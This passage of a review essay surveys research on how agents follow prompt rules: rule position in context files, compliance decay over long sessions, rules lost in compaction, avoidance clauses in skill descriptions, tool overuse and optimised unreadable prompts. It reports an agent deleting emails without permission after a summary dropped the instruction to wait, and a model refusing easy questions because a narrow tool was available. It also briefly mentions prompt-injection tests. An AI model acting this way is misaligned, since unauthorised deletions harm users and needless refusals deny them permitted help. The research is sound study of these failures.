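Such a result fails to reject the hypothesis that position has no effect, which is weaker than proving it. A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if position didn't matter, not how likely it is that position doesn't matter. If placing the rule early truly added three points, the experiment would still often produce data like these.

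McMillan had stronger evidence that two other features made no difference. He calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data favoured no effect by about ten to one for the length of the file, between 25 and 500 lines, and by nearly twenty to one for a contradictory rule in a second file. Agents added the comment to 64.1% of functions when an AGENTS.md file told them not to put comments inside functions, and to 63.7% when it didn't. He doesn't report a Bayes factor that supports the result on position.

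A large effect is still unlikely. According to McMillan's simulations, the experiment had a 99% chance of detecting a ten-point shift at one position. The measured gap between the first and last positions was 5.9 points, with a margin of error of about six, so the interval runs from about zero to nearly 12. McMillan treats that margin as an upper limit when he states that the experiment rules out effects above about six points. The true gap is probably much smaller than 12, because the measured gap was the largest of ten and the largest is usually an overestimate.

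The experiment also tests positions in only a small part of the prompt, since Claude Code's system prompt comes before the file, and the task and all the code the agent reads come after it. The result suggests that rearranging the rules in a CLAUDE.md file of ordinary length has little effect on whether the agent follows them. Moving a rule from the file to the end of the prompt might have a different effect.

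### Compliance as the session goes on

The number of functions an agent had already written affected compliance more than which line the rule was on. On average, each further function lowered the odds of compliance (the chance of complying divided by the chance of not complying) by about 5.6%. For example, an agent with an 80% chance of adding the required comment has odds of 4 to 1. After ten more functions, the odds would be 4 × 0.944^10 ≈ 2.2 to 1, or a chance of about 69%.

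The decline varied widely around that average, depending on the task. When agents built an analytics dashboard, the odds fell by about 17% per function. When they refactored a sidebar, the odds fell by 4.5%, and when they added a login system, there was no overall decline. Compliance also depended on the type of file. In the dashboard sessions, agents added the comment to 98% of the first few functions in component files, which define reusable parts of a page, but to only 14% of the late ones. In files that define whole pages and layouts, compliance stayed high throughout.

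The rule doesn't simply lose its effect as text accumulates. In sessions with at least one failure, agents typically first omitted the comment at the fourth function, and they still added it to 55% of the functions after that. Later in a session, agents might have written more of the kinds of code in which they tend to forget the comment, which would produce a decline even if distance from the rule had no effect. McMillan noticed the pattern while analysing the data and had not planned to test for it. A pattern in the same direction appeared in a second project and with Claude Opus 4.6, so chance is a poor explanation.

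This is still more useful to the writer of a context file than the result on position. An agent that obeys a rule in its first function may break it in the tenth, so a short trial can overstate how reliably the agent follows the rule. McMillan recommends hooks that repeat the rule during the work and programs that check the code afterwards. He tested neither, and each of his sessions involved a single request, unlike long conversations in which a user keeps adding messages.

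### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. Small models from 2024 gained several points from a good order, and some models from that period favoured rules at the start of a list while others favoured rules at the end. Newer and larger models seem less sensitive to what surrounds a rule. *LIFT* (2026) reports how well models followed the rules for one section of a document as the number of rules for other sections grew. Each increase lowered compliance by between almost nothing and 1.5% for the leading models, but by 5.5% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. If other rules hardly affect whether a model follows a given rule, the order of those other rules can't matter much.

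Whether position matters depends on the difficulty of the rules as well as their number, because position can affect compliance only if the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o obeyed a ban on commas 100% of the time when it was the only rule, so moving the rule could not have improved compliance. Seven mixed rules were already too many for Llama 3 8B, while the leading models of 2026 handled 500 keywords without difficulty. Rules can also conflict regardless of their order. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) tested rules in pairs and found that prompts whose pairs were hard to satisfy together had lower compliance overall.

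A model writing a short essay has to satisfy the whole list of rules at once, so the rules compete. In a coding session, the model applies one simple rule repeatedly, and compliance varies mainly with the coding task. McMillan's agents added the comment to 71.3% of functions when building the dashboard but to 45.1% when refactoring the sidebar. This 26-point gap is more than four times the largest difference between rule positions.

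Some studies are also too small to detect the effects writers care about. To reliably detect a change in compliance from 60% to 65%, an experiment needs nearly 1,500 independent outputs at each position, and functions from the same session are not independent. An operator who moves a prohibition to the top and tries the new prompt twenty times could easily see compliance rise or fall ten points by chance.

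## How prohibitions hold up over long sessions

The agents McMillan tested complied less as a coding session went on. Each reply, tool result and user message adds text between a prohibition stated once at the start and the next action it governs.

### Eight rules in a debugging session

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested how prohibitions hold up over long sessions in 4,416 trials with 12 models. In each trial, the model investigated a fault in a web application in a scripted conversation. On turn 2, the user told it to read a policy file containing eight formatting rules. Three required the model to begin every response with "STATUS:", include the incident ID INC-08453, and end with an audit tag. The other five prohibited bullet points, headings, code blocks, first-person pronouns and the word "however".

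The user then asked the model to keep investigating. On turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, depending on the trial, the user requested a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against all eight rules. Gamage ran three versions of the session:

- The plain version added nothing, so it measured the effect of a longer conversation.
- Another added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens that the task did not need.
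- The last added 20 descriptions of neutral monitoring tools instead, to show whether the length or the meaning of the added text mattered.

The table gives the percentage of reports that followed each rule in the plain version for Mistral Large 3, the model with the clearest decline. Each figure comes from 30 trials.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
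| No bullet points | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| No code blocks | 100 | 93 | 73 | 77 | 80 | 53 |
| No headings | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 97 | 87 |
| No "however" | 100 | 90 | 97 | 97 | 93 | 100 |
| No first person | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Include the incident ID | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| End with the audit tag | 100 | 100 | 97 | 93 | 97 | 100 |

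Compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, a drop too large to be chance, while every report included the incident ID. But compliance with two of the five prohibitions hardly declined, so the title's claim that prohibitions decay is too broad even for this model.

Gamage reports that three of the four models with results for individual rules (Mistral Large 3, Nemotron 120B and Qwen 3.5) broke prohibitions significantly more often than requirements. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, followed nearly every rule at every depth. In Nemotron and Qwen, however, the difference depends almost entirely on bullet points. Averaged over all rules and depths in the plain version, Qwen followed 85% of prohibitions and 79% of requirements, and Nemotron followed 91% and 84%. Qwen included the audit tag in fewer than half of its reports at every depth.

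The bullet-point rule may have been the hardest to follow. A timeline and a list of affected components lend themselves to bullet points, whereas a model can easily write a report without "however". Rana measured the same pull toward the forbidden output for single words. Gamage tried to rule out difficulty as the explanation by comparing the bullet-point ban with the incident-ID rule, and labelled both "hard". But the labels are Gamage's own judgment, and copying an ID that already appears throughout the conversation is probably easy. The study also had no sessions without the rules, so we can't tell how often the models would have used bullet points anyway.

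Compliance fell even though the policy file paired the prohibition with a positive alternative, as many guides recommend. The rule was to use numbered lists only and never bullet points.

For the other eight models, Gamage recorded only whether a report broke at least one rule. In the plain version, the share of reports that did rose between turns 5 and 25, from 3% to 47% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 16% to 27% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4.1 showed no steady trend, and GPT-4o broke at least one rule in nearly every trial from turn 5 onward.

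Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B were tested with the neutral tool descriptions. Gamage attributes 62% of the harm from the cloud-computing descriptions in Gemini, and all of it in Llama, to the descriptions' meaning, although the neutral text was somewhat longer. Across the study, however, the number of tokens predicted failures, while the number of turns did not. The amount of text therefore seems to matter in some models, but text that resembles the task may do more harm than the same amount of irrelevant text.

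### Diluted attention or copied habits

Gamage's preferred explanation is that the policy gets less of the model's attention as the conversation adds more text, until it can no longer override the model's usual style. Following a requirement depends less on that attention because the model can copy the required text from its own recent replies.

That copying could explain much of the result without any dilution. By turn 16, the conversation may contain a dozen replies with the incident ID, and each is an example for the next. A reply that leaves out bullet points gives the model no such distinctive text to copy. Once a reply contains bullet points, later replies can copy the violation.

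Gamage argues that copying can't be the whole explanation, because compliance with some requirements was low early on. But the way it later recovered fits copying well. Nemotron, for example, included the incident ID in 37% of its reports at turn 5 and in all of them at turn 25.

The experiment can't separate these explanations because each model saw its own earlier replies, so the distance from the policy and the number of replies to imitate grew together. Gamage suggests replacing those replies with ones that follow every rule. If compliance with the bullet-point ban still fell at turn 25, imitation of earlier violations could not be the cause. Gamage left this test to future work and had no access to the models' attention weights, so dilution remains a hypothesis.

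### How a prompt fades inside small models

Simple arithmetic shows why dilution is plausible. If a model spread its attention evenly, a prompt of P tokens would receive this share after t more tokens:

share = P / (P + t)

If a model spread its attention evenly, a 100-token prompt would receive about 9% of it after 1,000 more tokens and 1% after 10,000. Real models do not spread attention evenly, so Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how quickly a prompt's influence fades. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with identical text, and compared the model's activations along that text. Any difference had to come from the prompts.

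The difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^−α, with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 in most layers of the trained models, so each doubling of the text reduced it by about a third. When Xiang raised the attention paid to the prompt to cancel the dilution, the decline mostly disappeared or reversed, which is good evidence that dilution causes the fading in these models. The theorem in the title limits how slowly the influence can fade in the very long run, but it gives no useful prediction for texts as short as those Xiang measured.

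A prompt can also keep influencing a model through the text the model has already written. Xiang let two small models write freely and trained a classifier to identify which of two prompts had produced a passage. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect small differences between prompts, but it still identified the prompt's language 81% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model that starts in French keeps writing in French because its own recent text is French. So the copying that might explain Gamage's findings on requirements occurs at least in small models.

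Xiang then tested whether increasing a model's attention to the system prompt makes it follow the prompt more often. The prompt told small Qwen2.5 models to answer only in French. With increased attention, the share of 2,048-token answers written entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and from 84% to between 94% and 100% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

In eight-turn conversations with a user who wrote in English, the larger model stayed in French throughout 78% of the time normally and 91% of the time with the stronger boost. Each setting had only 32 conversations, so the difference is four conversations and could easily be chance. A constant boost worked about as well as one that grew with the length of the text.

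Extra attention also has drawbacks. In the long single answers, the larger model wrote about the instruction itself more often. The share of answers that did so in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. In another small model, a mild boost raised perplexity on ordinary text by 2.6%, meaning the model predicted that text slightly less well.

Users of commercial models can't adjust attention in this way. They can repeat a rule near the end of the prompt, which might have a similar effect, but Xiang didn't test that. The French rule is also mainly a requirement, so the result may not hold for prohibitions.

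### Newer models decline more slowly

Tests on more recent models show a smaller problem. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one standing rule per conversation, then asked related questions without mentioning the rule again. An answer counted as a success only if it followed the rule and dealt with the question. The average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12.

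In a pilot with 40 scenarios, models did worse in longer conversations. Success fell from 96% at turn 12 to 82.5% at turn 50 for GPT-5.4, and from 54% to 32.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a check of six models, not including Gemini, found a smaller drop when it scored only whether the answer followed the rule. Compliance was 94.4% at turn 12 and 90.3% at turn 50, a difference of three answers out of 72.

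After each failure, Zhu and Yuan returned to the same point in a copy of the conversation and asked the model to list its instructions. In 70 of 79 cases, it could still state the rule it had just broken. In one example, GPT-5.4 was told not to recommend products that cost more than $50, and eight turns later it recommended headphones for $349. An operator therefore can't check that a prohibition still works by asking the model to repeat it.

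Some of these failures have little to do with conversation length. At turn 50, the six models could always state their numerical rules but followed them only 79% of the time, and all five failures involved counting something within the answer. Models often get such counts wrong even when the rule is in the latest message, as the word-count experiments showed.

### When a summary deletes the rule

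In a very long session, the rule may no longer be in the prompt. When the context window is nearly full, the harness usually asks a model to summarize the work so far and replaces the conversation with that summary, a process called compaction. Summaries tend to keep the goal and the progress made, but often omit the rules about how to work.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the instruction to wait was missing from the summary.

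The user's "continue" may have contributed, since the agent received it only after compaction. The next comparison avoids this problem. With the same summary and mailbox, restating the rule in the user's message reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions from 30 to 13. In one reported session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, so a reminder would have to counteract that error too.

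*Governance Decay* (2026) supports the view that models break prohibitions in long sessions mainly because the rule goes missing. In its tests, seven models never broke an organization's policy while it was in the full prompt, but broke it in 30% of trials after one compaction. GLM broke the policy 60% of the time when the summary left it out, and never when the researchers put it back into the same summary. Violations of policies specific to one organization, which operators have to write themselves, rose by 50 points after compaction, compared with six points for safety norms that models learn in training.

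Leading coding agents lose rules in this way too. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied long programming tasks whose first message forbade copying the original program, using the internet, and wrapping or adapting the original. About one of the three prohibitions was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real user sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped specifications of what to build.

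An operator can prevent this loss by putting the rule in the system prompt. In the harness Salle and colleagues used, the prompt after compaction contained the original system prompt as well as the summary, so a prohibition in the system prompt would have survived word for word. The same sentence in the user's first message survived only if the summary repeated it. Wang and colleagues propose a program that extracts such rules from the conversation and attaches them to the summary. The program preserved more than 90% of the rules they had inserted into test conversations, whereas ordinary compaction preserved 17% on average.

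### Safe turn depth and reminders

When a rule remains in the prompt but loses influence, Gamage recommends repeating it before the model reaches its safe turn depth. This is the turn at which compliance with a particular rule falls below 50%, estimated by drawing a straight line between the tested turns on either side. For Mistral's bullet-point rule with the cloud-computing descriptions added, compliance was 53% at turn 10 and 37% at turn 13, which gives:

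10 + (53 − 50) / (53 − 37) × 3 ≈ 10.6 turns

The term "safe depth" is misleading, because half the reports already break the rule at that point. With the extra tool descriptions, Mistral complied only 50% of the time at turn 5. The estimated depth is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.0 to 16.7 turns. Gamage gives Qwen a safe depth of 7.1 turns, but that figure matches the plain version, without the extra descriptions. With them, Qwen followed the rule in only 10% of reports at turn 5, so it had no safe depth within the tested range.

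Gamage states that repeating the rules restores compliance, but no version of the experiment included a reminder. Zhu and Yuan did test reminders, and the table gives the percentage of successful answers at turn 12. The last column combines a reminder on every turn with a program that checks each answer and lets the model retry up to twice.

| Model | No reminder | One reminder | Reminder every turn, with checking |
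|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0 | 97.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96.0 | 97.6 | 98.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0 | 92.0 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0 | 65.6 | 78.4 |

Reminders helped most where there was the most room to improve. Zhu and Yuan estimate that repeating the rule every turn, which uses 13% more tokens, accounts for 62% of the improvement in the last column, with the rest coming from rewording the rule and checking the answers. For every model but Gemini, the gains are too small to be reliable in a test of this size. The results also combine requirements and prohibitions, so they don't show how much a reminder helps models follow a prohibition that is still in the prompt.

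Automatic reminders can cause models to follow a rule that the user has since changed. In 35 conversations where the user had cancelled or revised a rule, the models wrongly followed the old version in one conversation when there was no reminder. They did so in 26 when the harness kept repeating the old version, and in none when the reminder was updated.

There is little evidence on how long a reminder should be. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared ways of keeping a model in an assigned role, and found that repeating the full role description worked slightly better than a short prompt to remember it. That advantage was uncertain, and staying in character is a different task from obeying a prohibition.

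### Giving the whole prompt twice

Some users include the entire prompt twice at the start instead of adding reminders later. A model processes text in order, so it can't use the later parts of a prompt when processing the first words. Throughout the second copy, it can use all of the first.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested the effect of repeating the prompt on seven models, using questions with known answers. When the models answered without reasoning first, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. Adding full stops to make the prompt equally long did not help, so the benefit came from the repeated content. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition improved accuracy in 5 comparisons, reduced it in 1 and tied in 22. Reasoning models often restate the question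 themselves, which may be why a second copy adds little.

Later tests found smaller or mixed effects. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) reports that repeating the question raised the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 model by 3.09 points when the prompt asked for a direct answer, but by only 0.67 points with default prompts. In *PARTREP* (2026), full repetition lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 62.5% to 60.3% for Qwen 2.5 and from 74.0% to 72.9% for Gemma 4.

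All these studies measured whether models answered single questions correctly, not whether they obeyed a rule, and Leviathan and colleagues left multi-turn conversations to future work. Doubling a system prompt also leaves both copies at the start of the session, so by turn 25 the second is almost as far from the current reply as the first.

### Early in the text is far from the action

A rule on the first line of a prompt is furthest from the agent's next action, and the distance grows throughout the session. Moving a prohibition from the end of the system prompt to the beginning adds a few hundred or a few thousand tokens to that distance, which is tiny compared with the text that accumulates over an hour of tool results.

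Factors other than distance also matter. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied real coding sessions up to various points and ended each copy with an unrelated question. Changes in the model's usual style often appeared by the earliest point they measured and did not grow steadily afterwards. Filler text of the same length did not have the same effect, so the content of the session mattered. They also ended some prompts with an instruction to output one command with no introduction and no markdown. Some Anthropic models broke this instruction even though it was the most recent text, so placing a prohibition next to the action it governs doesn't guarantee compliance.

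A prohibition that matters throughout a session is better placed in the system prompt than in the first user message, provided the harness preserves the system prompt during compaction. The harness can also repeat the rule when the relevant action becomes possible. For example, an agent that must not delete emails without approval could receive that rule again with the list of messages it is about to sort. The evidence for such a reminder is strongest when a summary has removed the original rule. A hook that blocks deletion until the user approves is safer than a reminder.

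## Telling an agent when not to use a tool or skill

An avoidance case is a statement of when not to use a tool, skill or procedure. It can prevent a wrong choice only if the model receives it before choosing. This is easy with ordinary tools because the harness normally puts every tool's description in the prompt.

According to Anthropic's *The Complete Guide to Building Skills for Claude*, the system prompt always contains each skill's name and a description of up to 1,024 characters. The model opens a skill's main text only if the skill seems relevant, and opens linked files only when it needs them. Instructions in the main text about when not to use the skill therefore can't stop the model from opening it by mistake. At best, the model stops using the skill after reading them.

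The framework described in mcp-methods' *Writing Effective Skills*, however, copies a skill's full text into the description of the tool with the same name, so the model sees even the skill's last section before it chooses a tool.

### "Do not use for" in skill descriptions

The documentation of Agent Skills, the open format Anthropic published, says that a skill's description "carries the entire burden of triggering". It recommends erring on the side of pushiness by listing situations where the skill applies even if the user doesn't name the subject. *skill-creator.md*, a copy of Anthropic's skill for writing skills, explains that this is because Claude tends not to use skills when they would help.

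If a skill activates on the wrong requests, Agent Skills and Anthropic both suggest stating in its description what it is not for. Anthropic's example is a data-analysis skill whose description lists statistical modelling, regression and clustering, then adds "Do NOT use for simple data exploration (use data-viz skill instead)".

Anthropic's published skills follow the same order. Camunda's *Skills Catalog* reproduces the Word document skill's description, which ends by ruling out PDFs, spreadsheets, Google Docs and unrelated coding tasks. The mcp-methods guide, based on a reading of Anthropic's skills, describes the usual pattern: what the skill does, when to use it, less obvious cases where it applies, and when to skip it.

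Anthropic advises putting critical instructions at the top of a skill's main text, but this advice is for cases where Claude opens the skill and then ignores them. None of this guidance gives figures for how often a skill opens when it shouldn't, either with and without a clause saying when not to use it, or with that clause in different places.

Writers can test how often a skill opens when it shouldn't. Agent Skills suggests writing about 20 realistic requests, roughly half of them near misses that share words with the skill but need something else. For a skill that analyses CSV files (tables stored as plain text), one near miss is a request for a script that uploads each row to a database. Each request is run three times, and the skill passes a near miss if it opens in fewer than half the runs. A skill that wrongly opens 30% of the time would still pass about 78% of the time, so comparing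 two versions of a clause takes more runs.

### Skills that state their own limits

Avoidance cases in the longer text of a skill have had a more careful test. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Not to Imitate*, built a system called Boundary-Aware Skill Memory, which writes skills from logs of an agent's earlier tasks. Each skill has seven fields. For a refund skill, they might read:

| Field | Possible content |
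|---|---|
| Goal | Refund an order |
| Procedure | Find the order, check the payment, issue the refund |
| Tools | find_order, issue_refund |
| Applicability conditions | The customer has given an order number |
| Risk cues | The order already shows a refund |
| Avoidance rules | Do not call issue_refund for an order already refunded |
| Recovery notes | If the search fails, ask for the order number again |

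Lin and colleagues call the last four the boundary fields. The goal, procedure and tools come from successful tasks, while failures provide evidence for the risk cues, avoidance rules and recovery notes. A program selects the skills that best match the current task and inserts them into the prompt, so the model doesn't decide whether to open them. The experiment therefore tests whether avoidance cases improve the choice of a tool once the model has the skill's text, and doesn't test short descriptions.

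The main measurement is the wrong-tool margin, taken just before the model names a tool:

margin = highest score of a wrong tool − highest score of the correct tool or of using no tool

The scores are logits, the numbers a model converts into probabilities. A margin of m means the first token of the wrong option is e^m times as likely as the first token of the best acceptable option. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B when the selected skill resembled the task but did not apply.

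| Skill text in the prompt | Margin | Wrong option is more likely by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.31 | 1,500 |
| Goal, procedure and tools | 10.71 | 45,000 |
| The same, plus irrelevant text | 6.60 | 740 |
| The same, plus more procedure | 5.14 | 170 |
| All seven fields | 2.26 | 10 |

The model was more likely to make the wrong choice with a skill that explained only how to do something than with no skill. The boundary fields reversed this and also reduced how often the model called the wrong tool. But the margin was still positive, at 2.26, so on average the model still favoured the wrong tool.

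The two rows with added text control for length, and they show that much of the improvement did not depend on avoidance cases. Adding the boundary fields lowered the margin by 8.45, while adding the same amount of extra procedure lowered it by 5.57, about two thirds as much. Irrelevant text lowered it by about half as much as the boundary fields did. By Lin and colleagues' figures, the content of the fields can therefore explain only a third to a half of the effect, though they are right that length can't explain all of it.

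Lin and colleagues also tested whether the model used the content of the boundary fields. They kept the prompt the same but blocked attention to those fields from the position where the model chooses a tool, and the margin rose by 3.45. Blocking attention to the procedure, or to a random stretch of the same length, did not have this effect. This is good evidence that the fields themselves influenced the choice. Lin and colleagues report that the block restored 69.4% of the difference between skills with and without boundary fields. By the margins in the table, 3.45 is about 41% of that difference, so the higher figure may come from a different set of cases. In the larger Qwen3-14B, the same block raised the margin by 0.27.

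### Results on complete tasks

A better score for the next token is useful only if the agent then completes more tasks. Lin and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, which has 168 tasks in simulated apps, and on BFCL, which has 800 tasks that require function calls over several turns. In a quarter of the BFCL tasks, a function the agent needs is missing, and the agent has to avoid calling a similar one instead. The table gives the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-32B completed.

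| Skill text | AppWorld | BFCL, all tasks | BFCL, missing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 43.50 | 45.5 |
| Goal, procedure and tools | 66.1 | 46.75 | 49.0 |
| The same, plus applicability conditions | 60.1 | 46.38 | 47.0 |
| All seven fields | 76.2 | 46.88 | 51.0 |

On AppWorld, the agent completed 17 more tasks with the boundary fields than with procedures alone. On BFCL, it completed one more out of 800. It completed four more tasks where a function was missing, but six fewer ordinary tasks, where caution is less useful. The far larger Qwen3.5-397B completed three more tasks on each test with the boundary fields.

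Applicability conditions on their own lowered Qwen3-32B's results on both tests but helped Qwen3-14B. Conditional wording also lowered compliance in the coding experiments, although a condition for using a skill serves a different purpose from an "if" in a rule.

The AppWorld gain can't be credited to the text alone, because the full system also includes programs that check proposed tool calls and insert a hint after a failure. Lin and colleagues tested some of the parts separately on Qwen3-8B. With the boundary text but no repair after failures, the agent completed 29.2% of AppWorld tasks, slightly fewer than the 29.8% it completed with no skills. The full system reached 36.3%. On BFCL, however, most of the gain came from the text, which raised the score from 33.9% with procedures alone to 38.4%.

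Removing only the avoidance rules from the full system made no difference on AppWorld and lowered the BFCL score by 0.9 points. The rules mattered more on AgentDojo, a test in which the agent's data contains hidden malicious instructions. Without the rules, the agent completed 30.9% of its tasks instead of 35.9%, and attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time instead of 5.9%. So avoidance rules can help an agent, but the largest gain in the study came mainly from other parts of the system.

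### Whether the avoidance case has to come first

Lin and colleagues did not vary the order of the fields. Their prompt always listed the goal, procedure and tools of the selected skills, followed by each skill's boundary fields if they matched the current situation closely enough. The avoidance rules therefore helped when placed after the procedure, which is where they also appear in Anthropic's published descriptions.

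An earlier position might have worked even better than the end. To find out, someone would have to write two versions of each description with the same sentences, putting the avoidance case first in one and last in the other, and run both on many near misses. McMillan found little effect from moving a rule within a 250-line file, so moving the avoidance case within a 1,024-character description probably matters much less than moving it from the main text into the description.

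### A tool that discourages answers

Models also infer limits that their instructions don't state. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 easy questions, first with no tool and then with a related tool that the question didn't require. For example, they asked about the atmosphere while a tool for current weather was available. Correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5% when the tool was available.

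Unnecessary calls explain only some of this drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called the tool for fewer than 8% of the questions, yet its share of correct answers dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%. It could name the instrument that measures wind speed when it had no tool, but when the tool was available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It apparently treated the tool's narrow purpose as a limit on what it was allowed to answer.

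Paturi and colleagues then added a four-sentence instruction to the system prompt (they call it one sentence). It states that tools are optional and that "their availability does not limit your general knowledge", and tells the model to use a tool only when a question requires it and otherwise to answer directly. The table shows the effect, in percentages, on questions that did not need the tool and on a separate set that did.

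| Model | Correct without needing the tool: before | After | Used the tool when needed: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0 | 83.6 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.4 | 64.4 | 85.8 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4 | 93.8 | 99.2 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 | 93.4 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.6 | 95.2 | 94.4 | 72.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100.0 | 97.6 | 99.6 | 89.8 |

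The instruction raised correct answers by up to 45.6 points. Only two models clearly used needed tools less often with it, and both had hardly any of the problem it was meant to fix, so an operator should check for that problem before adding the instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro still called the needed tool, but its correct answers on questions that required one fell from 95.4% to 86.8%.

Each model answered each question only once per condition, but the largest changes are far too large to be due to chance. We can't tell which of the four sentences helped. Most of their text gives permission or says what to do, so the result supports explaining a tool's scope more than prohibiting its use. The models are also old by current standards.

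### General appeals to use fewer tools

A writer might prefer one general instruction to spelling out when not to use each tool. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested six open models with five versions of the prompt, which either said tool use was mandatory, gave no instruction about it, said to use tools only if necessary, said tools were expensive and should be used sparingly, or said not to use any. The tasks ranged from simple sums to questions about invented facts that only a tool could answer.

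With no instruction about limiting tool use, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" hardly changed their behaviour. Telling them to use tools "sparingly" reduced calls, but often cut calls they needed as well as unnecessary ones. For each call cut per task, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by about 17 points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception and lost almost no accuracy when it made fewer calls.

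Asking models to reason first about whether they needed a tool prevented some unnecessary calls. But Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it described a tool call without then making a valid one.

The models' activations did contain information about whether a task needed a tool. Sun and colleagues trained a probe on each model's activations from before it began to answer. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, the probe ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time. When the researchers used the probe's prediction to write the first sentence of the answer, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. Users of commercial models can't do this because they have no access to the activations.

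Models overuse tools partly because of how they are trained. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, found that models made more tool calls as training went on if the reward depended only on a correct final answer. A reward that also took efficiency into account cut calls by 61% to 67% with no loss of accuracy. When given only irrelevant tools, leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, correctly avoided using them 80.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for open models.

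These experiments show that general appeals give only coarse control over tool use. Neither tested a rule for when not to use a particular tool, such as "do not use the calculator for sums under 1,000", which would leave less to the model's judgment.

### Models that open skills too readily

Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, tested the stage that descriptions are supposed to control. Their agents started with only a skill's name and short description, as in ordinary use. The score for each task combined opening the right skill with following it:

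score = 0 if the agent did not open the skill, otherwise 0.7 × requirements followed + 0.3 × prohibitions respected

In one test, six models attempted 53 tasks that overlapped with a skill's topic but did not need the skill. The models that scored highest on ordinary tasks tended to be the worst at avoiding unneeded skills.

This is weaker evidence of a conflict between the two abilities than it appears. The models behaved alike on 44 of the 53 tasks, so the whole difference comes from the other nine. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrongly opened a skill on seven of those. Opening skills readily also raises a model's score. In Claude Code, GPT-5.5 opened the right skill 97% of the time and GLM-5.1 only 32%, but once they had opened it, they followed almost the same share of its requirements (62.5% and 63.8%). Han and colleagues may therefore have measured mostly how readily models open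 skills. Similarly, a description that urges the model more strongly to use a skill could increase both right and wrong openings.

Whether the models opened the skill also depended on the type of request. None of the six opened it when the task clearly showed that it did not apply, for example by naming a different software framework. But all six sometimes opened it when asked for a document that was on the skill's subject but did not need its procedure. An avoidance clause could name such requests, but Han and colleagues did not compare descriptions with and without one.

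In both harnesses, every model respected a larger share of a skill's prohibitions than of its requirements. But much of that compliance did not come from reading the skill. In Claude Code, four models opened the right skill in fewer than half their runs, yet they respected 58% to 66% of the prohibitions across all runs, compared with 46% to 70% in the runs where they opened it. Compliance with requirements was clearly higher when the models opened the skill, at 58% to 64%, compared with 44% to 48% across all runs.

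Opening too few skills was often a larger problem than opening the wrong one. When Han and colleagues increased the number of installed skills from one to ten, most of the new failures were runs in which the agent opened no skill, and it still rarely chose the wrong one. An instruction not to use a skill would add to those failures if it ruled out too much. It is safer to add one only after a skill has opened for the wrong request, and to limit it to requests of that kind.

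## Strings that people cannot read but models can

The rules discussed so far were all in ordinary language, but models can also follow some text that looks like nonsense to people. For example, one string made of "bundcules", a few Cyrillic letters and "stars efect" has much the same effect on the chat model Vicuna-7B as "Describe the star formation process." Unlike the abbreviations and symbols that some people use to shorten their prompts, such strings come from a program that repeatedly changes tokens and keeps the changes that improve a score.

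Models can use such strings, but unreadable instructions are justified only if they work better than readable text. They once did, on narrow tasks with older models.

### Searched prompts for older models

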